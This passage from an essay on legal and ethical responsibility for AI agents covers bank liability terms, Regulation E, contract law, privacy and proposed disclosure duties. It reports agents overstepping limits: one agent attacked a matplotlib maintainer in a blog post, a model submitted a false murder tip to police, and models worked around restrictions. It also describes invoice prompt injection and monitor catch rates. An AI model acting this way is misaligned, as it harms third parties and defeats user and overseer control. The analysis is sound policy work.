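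A ban is hard to enforce when customers hand over their passwords. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported on 23 October that major banks were detecting unvetted agents inside customers' accounts.

In November several banks addressed liability for AI agents' actions in their contracts. Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that cautions customers against using third-party AI agents. If a customer gives an agent her login details, Citi will treat "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". It will do the same for anyone else who uses those details after they have been "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed". A thief who steals the password from the agent's developer would therefore count as acting with her permission.

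The agreement covers a case almost exactly like the payment to Morrison. The customer is responsible if an agent misinterprets her instructions, does something unintended or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". Citi accepts no duty to investigate, even if the agent's action conflicts with her instructions. These terms don't apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

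Other banks took similar positions, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). PNC changed its terms on 18 November. Citizens emailed customers the same week to warn that they are responsible for everything an AI assistant does. Wells Fargo's terms, in force from 24 November, count AI agents as customers' representatives and treat a representative's transactions as authorised even if the customer did not want or intend them.

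The idea behind these terms is older than AI agents. An earlier version of Citi's *Terms & Conditions*, which has no AI section, already treated any access with valid codes as "duly authorized", no matter who used them. The November change mostly clarifies how this rule applies to agents.

### The banks' reasons and the replies

Citi told reporters that it wanted customers to understand the risk of sharing their login details and their responsibility for what an agent does in their accounts. The banks have a reasonable case for not refunding the Morrison payment. The customer's bank never saw her instruction, had no contract with the agent's developer and received a normal-looking transfer to someone she had paid before. If it had to refund every such payment, its other customers would pay for the mistakes of software that the bank had advised against.

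Banks could also lose money if agents become common. Albu describes a report in which the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that agents could automatically move idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. American checking accounts pay 0.1% on average. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings. Banks therefore have a reason to discourage even agents that work perfectly, though their security concerns may still be sincere.

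White House adviser David Sacks replied that customers had shared their data willingly and that the agents' visits were "in no way cyberattacks", according to Vogel (2026) in *EqualAI CEO*. Vogel, who runs a nonprofit that promotes AI governance, thinks each side is partly right, because nobody has settled what authorisation means when software acts. She wants companies to decide before launch who investigates an agent's unauthorised actions, who can stop them and how users get their money back.

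The main objection on the customer's side is that she can't negotiate the terms. Citi treats continued use of its website as acceptance of any changes, so under its terms someone who logs in to pay her rent has agreed to Section H. Logging in is even weaker evidence of consent than clicking through a permission prompt. She could change banks, but that helps less when several large banks adopt similar terms within weeks.

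Federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their guidance for much of 2026, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents onto customers.

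### Unauthorised transfers under Regulation E

A bank's terms can't override Regulation E, which implements the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and limits what consumers lose when someone takes money from their accounts electronically without permission. If a customer reports a stolen password within two business days of learning about the theft, she loses at most $50. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500. If she fails to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she can lose everything taken between that deadline and her report.

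The limits apply even to careless customers. Under the official commentary on the regulation, writing a PIN on a debit card does not increase the customer's liability, and an agreement with her bank cannot increase it either. The bank must also prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

Who bears the loss therefore depends on whether the transfer was unauthorised. Under the regulation, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave someone her card or password, that person's transfers count as authorised until she tells the bank that they no longer are. The commentary applies this exception to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority she gave them, and makes her fully liable.

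If the customer had given her password to her brother and he had paid the wrong Dan, she would bear the loss. An agent is not a "person" under the regulation, which defines the word as covering human beings and organisations, but this doesn't obviously help her. If the agent is only a tool, she presumably initiated the transfer herself by using it. If the company that runs the agent initiated it, the case resembles the brother's, because she gave the company her password. Either way, she would probably bear the $2,000 loss, even without Citi's new terms.

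The terms matter more when a thief is involved. Here is how Regulation E might apply to four versions of the case:

| What happened | Who would probably bear the $2,000 | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent misread the instruction and paid Morrison | The customer | Whether courts will treat an agent like a relative or co-worker |
| A thief stole the password from the agent's developer | The bank, except for $50 if she reports the theft promptly | Whether giving the password to an agent counts as permission for whoever gets it next |
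| A thief hid an instruction in an invoice, and the agent obeyed it | Unclear | Whether the thief or the agent initiated the transfer |
| The agent paid Morrison after she had told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | The bank | Whether the bank can tell the agent from the customer when both use her password |

Citi's position looks weakest in the second row. The customer never gave the thief her password, and a contract can't make an unauthorised transfer authorised just by calling it that. Section H makes an exception for "applicable law" in its sentence about the agent's errors but not in the one about leaked passwords. The federal limits apply whether or not a contract mentions them, but a customer who reads the terms may believe she has no claim and never make one.

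The hidden instruction is harder to classify. Because the thief never had the password, it is more like tricking someone's assistant into paying a false invoice than stealing login details. American law gives consumers much less protection when a fraudster persuades them to send the money themselves, and a bank could argue that persuading their agent is the same thing.

송 reports that no court or regulator seems to have tested how these rules apply to AI agents. In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026) warned in January that agents could greatly increase banks' liability under the regulation. That risk may help explain why banks rewrote their terms before the first big dispute.

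Who bears the loss also depends on the method of payment. Regulation E generally doesn't cover wire transfers. State commercial law gives banks more protection for these transfers if they followed an agreed security procedure. Under Citi's agreement, a transfer may be final even if the account number belongs to someone other than the named recipient.

### Contracts made by software

The payment to Morrison was not part of a contract with him. If the agent had instead hired a roofing company by agreeing to a non-refundable $2,000 deposit on its website, the customer might argue that she never consented to the contract.

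She would have trouble with the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. Section 14 allows "electronic agents" to form a contract with each other even if no individual knew about or reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. It also allows a person to form a contract with an electronic agent. The act's definition of an electronic agent fits AI agents well, since it covers programs that initiate actions or respond to messages without a person reviewing them.

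Section 14 prevents either side from escaping a contract merely because software made it, but it doesn't settle whether a particular customer is bound. Under another section, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was her act, and the statute's official comments treat a program as the tool of whoever uses it. This works well for a program that orders paper whenever stocks fall below ten boxes. If a customer asked for quotes and the agent signed a contract, it is less clear that the purchase was her act.

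The drafters assumed in their comments that electronic agents work within preset programming. But they added that AI might one day allow programs to act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

UETA also lets an individual cancel a transaction after making an error with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. This would help a customer who typed 20 instead of 2 on a website with no confirmation page. It probably would not help someone whose own agent typed the 20, because the provision refers to an error "made by the individual".

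Courts can also cancel a contract if one side knew the other was making a serious mistake, but this test is hard to apply when programs do the trading. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a technical failure, and the exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that the exchange had no right to do so. The court considered what the programmer knew when writing the software, which made sense because the program always followed its code. Nobody writes an AI agent's individual steps in advance, so courts will need another way to apply the test to agents.

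### Claims against the agent's developer

The customer might have a better argument against the developer, since its product misread a clear instruction. Vogel describes a similar but smaller loss, which *Forbes* first reported. The investor Jason Yeh only wanted an agent called Instinct to look up which restaurants had tables free for dinner. The agent went ahead and reserved one, so he faced a $200 charge for cancelling, which he had never agreed to.

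CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises a law firm's analysis of such claims. A customer could argue that the agent was defectively designed, that it lacked safeguards or that the developer failed to warn her about its limitations. But in most American states, product liability law covers injuries and property damage, not purely financial losses. Her remaining claims would depend largely on her contract with the developer, and consumer software contracts commonly limit damages to a small sum.

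California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm. The customer still has to prove her claim, and the developer can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the mistake, that something else caused the loss or that she was partly at fault for giving the agent her full password. The law also applies to users, so if someone sued the customer over what her agent did, she couldn't use the autonomy defence either.

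Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson takes a similar view of the autonomy defence. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, according to Brinsa, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed that it had followed human instructions. But the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had broken its written rules, and the customer's agent did not follow hers.

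Ferguson's remarks are not law, and his record suggests he would not hold developers liable for everything their agents do. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, a writing tool that people could use to produce fake reviews, arguing that a company is not liable just because its product could be used to deceive. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading customers about what its AI could do. On that approach, the FTC might have a case if the developer had advertised that its agent always double-checks payments, though that wouldn't necessarily get the customer her $2,000 back.

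### Businesses that deploy agents

The customer would be in a much stronger position if the bank's own agent had paid the wrong Dan. Businesses have already tried to deny responsibility for what their software does, without much success.

After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

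British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate, and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

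The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information, so the decision didn't settle how far a business is bound by an agent that makes payments or signs contracts. But the tribunal's reasoning seems to apply more strongly to actions, because a business that lets software spend customers' money has chosen to give it more power than one that only lets it answer questions.

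A company that supplies AI to other businesses can also be directly liable. CPI describes a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. The court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday's tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Businesses can agree with their suppliers on who ultimately pays, but CPI notes that these agreements don't bind consumers or regulators.

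### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive wouldn't cover a European customer's $2,000 loss. The directive applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have to put it into national law by that date. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence, and the manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract.

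These are large advantages for someone facing a complicated AI system, but the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover a mistaken payment, which is a purely financial loss. If the agent had deleted her family photographs instead, she might have a claim. PocketOS would not, because its data was for business use and only individuals can claim.

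The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped people recover other kinds of loss by making it easier to sue someone whose carelessness led an AI system to cause harm. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal, and withdrew it later that year.

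The customer's claim would therefore depend mostly on her contract and on national law, which varies. French law allows compensation for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, while German law usually allows it only if there is a contract. EU rules on digital services would entitle her to have a faulty agent fixed or to pay less for it, but they leave damages to national law.

Under European payment law, a bank that pays the account number it received has generally carried out the payment correctly, even if the number belongs to the wrong person, though it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer before she authorises a transfer. This check wouldn't have caught the payment to Morrison, because his saved name and number match. It might catch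 an agent that enters Morris's name with Morrison's number, provided the agent stops at the warning.

### Three principles for placing the loss

Since existing law leaves so much open, courts and legislators will have to decide where these losses should fall. Three principles give different answers, depending on what went wrong:

| Principle | The agent misreads "Dan Morris" | A thief steals the password from the developer | The customer types the wrong name |
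| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whoever gave the instruction pays | Customer | Not the customer, who instructed nobody to take the money | Customer |
| Whoever could have prevented the loss most cheaply pays | Developer | Developer, or the bank if the transfer looked suspicious | Customer |
| Whoever profits from the activity pays | Developer | Developer | Developer |

The banks' terms rely on the idea that a person who gives an instruction should bear its consequences. This rule is simple to apply, and it protects people who deal with an agent in good faith. A bank or shop can't read a customer's conversation with her agent to find out what she meant. She also chose to use an agent and decided how much access to give it.

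But she told the agent to pay Morris. When a human assistant exceeds his instructions, his employer may have to honour what he did, but she can usually recover the loss from him. An AI agent has no money from which to recover it. If its user always bears the loss, she takes on all of an employer's duties without the right to recover from a careless assistant. Applied consistently, the principle would make her liable to the bank but let her recover the loss from the company that supplied the agent.

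The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the accidents they prevent. Suppose agents send one payment in 10,000 to the wrong person and each mistake costs $2,000, an average of 20 cents per payment. If the customer's time is worth $24 an hour, a 30-second check also costs 20 cents, so it only breaks even if it catches every mistake. Suppose the developer can instead spend $1 million on software that compares the payee's full name with the customer's instruction. Over 100 million payments, this costs one cent each, so it pays for itself if it prevents more than one mistake in 20.

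These figures are invented, but developers do have an advantage of scale. A developer can fix a fault once for everyone, while each customer has to check for herself and may often miss mistakes. The developer also has the records that would show why the agent chose Morrison.

The bank could do more about theft by stopping unusual transfers, or by giving agents their own form of access that allows only small payments to a few approved payees. At present, many customers who want an agent to pay bills have to give it a password to the whole account. But if banks had to pay for every mistake an agent made, they would have even more reason to block agents altogether, and they may have the legal power to do so. CPI reports that in March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon accounts because Amazon had not given permission, even though the account owners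 had. The case is on appeal.

Under the profit principle, whoever gains from a risky activity should pay for the harm it regularly causes. This is one reason employers pay for their employees' mistakes. A developer can add the cost to the price of its agent, so that all users pay a little instead of one unlucky person paying $2,000. The case for charging the developer is stronger if it also earns money on transactions, as Meta plans to do when Muse completes a sale. The bank earns almost nothing from the payment to Morrison and may lose deposits to agents, so the principle gives little reason to charge the bank.

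The profit principle alone, though, would make the developer pay even when the customer typed the wrong name. The customer benefits from the agent too, and she has less reason to be careful if she never bears the loss. The principle also doesn't determine who should pay when nobody profits, as when someone runs a free, open-source agent on her own computer.

For the Morrison payment, the developer would bear the loss under the prevention and profit principles, and also under the instruction principle once the customer can recover from whoever supplied her assistant. A sensible rule might require the developer to refund losses from clear misreadings, perhaps after the customer bears the first $50. She would bear the whole loss if she named the wrong person or ignored a clear warning. For stolen passwords, the bank could refund her under the existing limits and then claim the money from a developer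 whose poor security caused the theft.

Such a rule would lead to disputes about what counts as a clear instruction. If she had typed only "Pay Dan", it would be hard to say whether she was vague or the agent should have asked which Dan she meant. Some customers would also blame the agent for payments they regretted. The developer should have to produce the instruction and the agent's log, since it holds both, and refund the customer if it can't. A small developer might not have the money for refunds, so legislators would probably need to require developers to have insurance before offering an agent that makes payments.

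## What is owed to people affected by someone else's agent?

The customer chose to use an agent, but Dan Morrison, the man it paid by mistake, did not. He now has to spend his own time returning $2,000 that isn't his.

A user can consent only for herself, unless other people have authorised her to consent for them. A roofer's customer can let an agent spend her money, but she can't let it lie to the roofer about when he will be paid, because the lie would wrong him. This is true even if she reads every permission prompt carefully.

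Most of what people do to each other needs no consent. Anyone may email a stranger, walk into a shop or publish a fair criticism. A reasonable starting rule is that an agent may do to other people only what its user could rightly do to them herself. But agents make some acts much easier. Most people who wanted to argue with 50 companies would give up after one or two because of the time it takes. An agent can write to all 50 in an afternoon, leaving someone at each company with a message to read.

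The people affected have five main interests at stake: not being deceived about who is acting, their time and attention, their reputation, their privacy, and control over their own systems. One person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues used an agent to send WeChat messages at set times, and a friend who gets one may be deceived into thinking he has just remembered her. Vogel mentions an agent that phoned a bank without authorisation to file a complaint, which presumably took up the time of somebody at the bank.

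### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun, which ran on the open-source software OpenClaw, used the account crabby-rathbun to propose a small change to make the library faster. According to Willison (2026), Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

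In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for the refusal. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, to limit the work for volunteers. He had also set this task aside for beginners to learn on, and had spent longer describing it than the change would have taken him. The maintainers later decided the speed-up was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

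Shambaugh says the agent's post, which was about 1,100 words long, contained obvious factual errors. Even so, about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. That is his own rough count, but it is plausible, since few readers will check the facts of a stranger's dispute over a charting library.

The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. He treats the response to this error as an example of accountability working. Readers knew which publication to complain to, the reporter apologised, and the site withdrew the article. As far as anyone could tell, no one was answerable in this way for the agent's post.

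### Looking for the operator

Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to come forward, anonymously if they liked, and to prove it by posting a code from one of the agent's accounts. A reader showed him how to extract the agent's public activity from GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work. The agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. The round-the-clock activity is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't show who started it or what they told it to do.

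Six days after the attack, the operator published an anonymous statement. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see if it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, manage its own schedule and blog about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it went out. After the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to "act more professional".

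The operator's precautions mainly protected the operator. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. It also switched between models from several companies, so none of those companies could see everything it did. Only one line in the file that defined the agent's personality concerned other people. It was an instruction to behave decently and keep private things private, and it ended "Everything else is fair game." The same file contained a description of the agent as a programming god and an instruction not to stand down when it was right. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared.

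Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. These are only his estimates, and nobody can check the operator's statement. He thinks it makes little difference to people in his position which of these is true, since the attack does the same damage in each case.

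Whether the operator ordered the attack makes some difference to the remedy. If they did, the agent was a tool for an old kind of harassment, and better supervision of it would not have helped. If they didn't, they still gave software a public platform, told it not to consult them and left it running for six days after it had attacked someone. In both cases, they owed Shambaugh an explanation and a correction. He got a partial explanation, and the agent posted its own apology, but the attack stayed up.

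The account went quiet around the time Shambaugh asked for a shutdown, possibly because of his request. He had found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt. So the operator has faced no consequences under their own name, and Shambaugh's only protection against a repeat is the word of someone he can't identify.

### A false tip about a murder

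The matplotlib operator was a private person who didn't want to be found. In Philadelphia the agent belonged to its developer, but the police still didn't learn of its false report for almost three months.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes incidents that arose in the company's own testing and work, so no customer had asked for any of them. In one of them, Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders.

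ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the text of the tip the model submitted at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. The tip began "I may have information regarding this case" and included a claim to recall someone matching the description near the street named on the page, along with a request for the police to get in touch.

Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and making destructive submissions, but not filling in and sending forms. A temp given the same list would still have known not to invent a witness to a murder. As with PocketOS's rule about git commands, the list covered this case only if the reader understood its purpose.

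The tip went to spam and never reached a detective. Police didn't explain why, so it's unclear whether a filter caught it for a good reason or by luck. If it had got through, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, and a family might have heard about a new lead.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They said technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems sending false information to law enforcement, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that police officials also met Anthropic's representatives.

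Anthropic judged that the incidents it found had minimal real-world impact. It said it was changing its training and had notified each government agency involved. It attributed most of the incidents to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip doesn't seem to fit that description, since nothing had stopped the model from completing its task. The model had made up a task that required a false statement and then made the statement.

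The slow discovery was fairly typical. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. The record can't include incidents that nobody has noticed, so the typical delay may be longer.

### Other people's messages

Agents can also wrong people without writing anything false. For example, an agent that reads its user's inbox may read messages from people who never agreed to that.

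Suppose a woman asks her agent to find a date for her mother's birthday lunch and email the family. Her sister Anna has told her in a confidential message that she has chemotherapy on Thursdays. The agent finds the message, chooses Saturday, and tells eight relatives that it did so because of Anna's treatment. Everything in the email is true, and the woman had allowed the agent to read her inbox and send the email.

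Common definitions of privacy don't easily explain what went wrong. Anna gave up secrecy when she told her sister, and the user had exercised control over her own account. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004 that privacy is "contextual integrity", meaning that information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. To judge a flow of information, she asks who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and on what terms it passes (the transmission principle).

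| | Anna's message | The agent reads the inbox | The agent emails the family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | Anna | Her sister, through the agent | Her sister, through the agent |
| Recipient | Her sister | The company running the model | Eight relatives |
| Subject | Anna | Anna | Anna |
| Kind of information | Medical | Medical | Medical |
| Terms | In confidence | The company's contract with her sister | To explain a date |

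The subject and the kind of information are the same throughout, but the email to the family breaks the norm because the recipients and the terms have changed. Anna would be right to be angry with her sister even though a machine wrote the email.

The middle column is harder to judge. Email companies have scanned messages for spam for decades, and people who write to an executive know that an assistant may read the letter. But a spam filter doesn't need to keep a record of Anna's illness or connect it with her sister's calendar. Nissenbaum's account starts from existing norms but allows a new flow of information if it serves the purposes of the setting better. By that standard, the agent could reasonably search for messages about the lunch, but it would be hard to justify reading everything Anna had ever sent.

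How the company handles the messages afterwards also matters. Vogel describes reports that one tester of the personal agent Instinct couldn't get data deleted and that another received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her account. Those users could at least complain, but Anna can't because she doesn't know that the company has her message.

### Can a website owner refuse a customer's agent?

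Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court over this question. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. The public dispute began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026).

In its complaint, Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and of continuing after Amazon told it to stop. Amazon argued that a service that buys things for customers should operate openly and respect a shop's decision about whether to take part. It also said the agent put customers' accounts at risk. Perplexity replied that the agent works for the customer, with her login and her permission, and so has the same right to access the site as she does. It suggested that Amazon was really worried that agents don't look at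 adverts.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the March order that barred Comet's agent from customers' accounts, as PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026) reported. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. It reasoned that the user is the one who accesses the site. The court added that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

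Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Perplexity's agent may therefore shop on Amazon for now. The August decision lifted only a temporary order, and Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) noted that the lawsuit would continue.

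Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. That conclusion seems too broad to draw from an early ruling about hacking laws. The ruling leaves open whether a site could rely on its terms of use, and nothing in the reported reasoning stops a site from blocking agents by technical means.

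The court's reasoning could also be awkward for users, because if the visit is the customer's own act, her agent's mistakes during it may be hers too. If a developer tells an objecting shop that the agent is merely the customer, the developer can't fairly claim that the agent was beyond anyone's control when it bought the wrong television.

The ethical question is broader than the legal one. An owner's objection carries more weight when it rests on how the agent affects the owner or other people. Matplotlib's rule is a good example, because its volunteers put effort into helping beginners learn, and that effort is wasted on an agent. A shop has similar grounds to object if agents overload its site or expose customers' accounts to thieves. But if a customer's agent buys the same kettle she would have bought by hand, the shop loses little except the chance to show her adverts and recommendations.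 Amazon also competes with the agents it wants to keep out, since its own shopping agent, Buy for Me, makes purchases on other companies' websites.

As with the banks that block outside agents, an owner can cite security sincerely and still benefit from shutting out a rival.

### What four proposed duties would have done

Shambaugh wants policy on identifying AI agents, tracing their owners and making operators liable, with obligations on platforms to enforce it. Vogel wants companies to report their agents' failures as airlines report near misses. Four possible duties follow from proposals like these, and they would have had quite different effects in the three cases:

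| Duty | Matplotlib | Philadelphia | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclose that an agent is acting | Little, since the account was plainly an agent's | Police could have discarded the tip at once | Amazon could have recognised the agent and blocked it |
| Carry an identifier traceable to a person or company | Shambaugh could have reached the operator on the first day | Police could have contacted Anthropic in July | Little, since Amazon knew whose agent it was |
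| Offer a way to complain | The attack might have come down | Little, since police didn't know about the tip | Little, since Amazon had already objected |
| Give prompt notice of harm | The operator would have had to contact Shambaugh | Police would have heard sooner | Little, since Amazon knew about the visits |

Disclosure is the easiest duty to meet, and the case for it is strong when an agent addresses a person. Someone who knows that an agent sent a message can decide how much time to give it and how far to trust it. Existing law requires disclosure in some cases. Since 2019 California has prohibited bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. That law would have covered neither the tip nor the attack. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with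 an AI, unless it is obvious.

Disclosure carries a risk on websites that it doesn't carry in conversation, because a dominant shop could block every agent that identifies itself except its own. Letting agents hide would protect competition, but it would also prevent matplotlib from enforcing a sensible rule. A better compromise is to require agents to identify themselves while limiting the reasons a dominant company may refuse them. The company could refuse an agent that ignores security requirements, for example, but would have to accept any agent that meets the standards it sets for its own. A volunteer project could refuse agents for any reason, since a contributor it turns away can go elsewhere. Regulators would then have to make difficult judgments about which companies are dominant and whether a security rule is a pretext.

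### Tracing an agent without exposing its user

Knowing that an agent is acting doesn't help people much if nobody is accountable for it. According to Vogel, Senators Hawley and Murphy want the federal law against hacking to cover anyone who builds or runs an agent that recklessly does damage. Such a law would help victims only if they could find the operator.

An identifier that showed the user's name would reveal too much. A woman might ask her agent to look up clinics or divorce lawyers, and she shouldn't have to give each website her name. Even a number without a name would let companies combine her visits into a profile if her agent used the same one everywhere. A number plate is a better model, because other drivers can't read a name from it but the authorities can look up the owner after an accident. An agent could use a different number on each site, and the issuer could reveal the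 operator only after a credible complaint of harm.

Reading a public web page probably shouldn't require an identifier. The case for requiring one is stronger when an agent publishes something about a named person, reports someone to the authorities or signs a contract, because those acts can do serious damage and people already expect to be able to find out who did them.

People who run open-source agents on their own computers could ignore the requirement. Shambaugh similarly points out that the big AI companies' safeguards don't cover open models on personal machines. The sites where agents publish are better placed to enforce it. GitHub, for instance, could require a verified person behind every agent's account. But it can't always tell which accounts belong to agents, so it might end up demanding identification from human contributors who have good reasons to use a pseudonym.

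Determined harassers would get around any of this. The matplotlib operator, by their own account, was careless rather than malicious. The duty would do the most good with people like that, because someone who knows that a complaint will reach them has a reason to read what their agent is about to publish.

### Complaints and notice

A complaint has to reach a person who can stop the agent and undo what it did. Shambaugh could write to the agent through GitHub, and it answered. In one comment it wrote that its operator bore less responsibility because the guidance to stop arguing had come only after the attack. None of this got the post taken down, and a mailbox that another agent answers would be no better.

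Complaints also take time to handle, and agents can send them in bulk. A developer with millions of users could reasonably ask for a link to the message or a record of the visit before investigating, as long as the complaint form is short, since the people filling it in never chose to deal with the developer.

People can't use a right to complain if they don't know what has happened, so operators and developers should have a duty to tell them. Anthropic couldn't have known from its own records whether a detective had followed up the tip. The police found the tip in their files, and confirmed that it had gone to spam, only after Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic may well be right that the impact was minimal, but the person affected is often the only one who can say how bad the harm was, so a company shouldn't wait until it is sure the harm was serious before telling them.

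European data protection law generally gives organisations 72 hours after they discover a breach of personal data to tell the regulator. By that standard Anthropic's nine days would be too long, though most of the delay in Philadelphia came before the discovery. A deadline that starts only at discovery rewards companies that don't look for problems. The duty therefore needs to include checking, within a reasonable time, what agents have sent to outsiders. For a company that runs its own model on random websites and has full records of every form it submits, a few days seems reasonable. A private user can't be expected to audit her agent in the same way, but she can read the emails it has sent.

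## Which actions should be delegated, and under what supervision?

It takes time to read every email an agent sends, or to approve each one before it goes out. As with finished work, a check is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents (the chance of harm, times the chance of catching it, times the size of the loss) outweighs the effort of checking.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful action costs $5,000, and reading a permission prompt takes 20 cents' worth of the user's time. With no check, the average loss is $5 per action. The catch rates below come from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands:

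| Who checks | Catch rate | Value of the check per action | Average loss that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person who has already seen 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.25 | $4.75 |
| A person, averaged over all sessions | 13.6% | $0.68 | $4.32 |
| Anthropic's automated check | 89% | $4.45 | $0.55 |

On these figures, a 20-cent check breaks even at a catch rate of 4%, so even a tired user's glance is worth slightly more than it costs. But a second check adds much less. Requiring a person's approval as well as the automated check would have stopped only six more of the 1,053 planted commands, which makes the person's glance worth about 3 cents. The loss would have to exceed about $35,000 for that glance to be worth its cost.

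A person's attention is worth far more where harmful actions are common. If software could pick out a group of actions in which one in 20 was harmful, each glance would be worth $34 at the same 13.6% catch rate.

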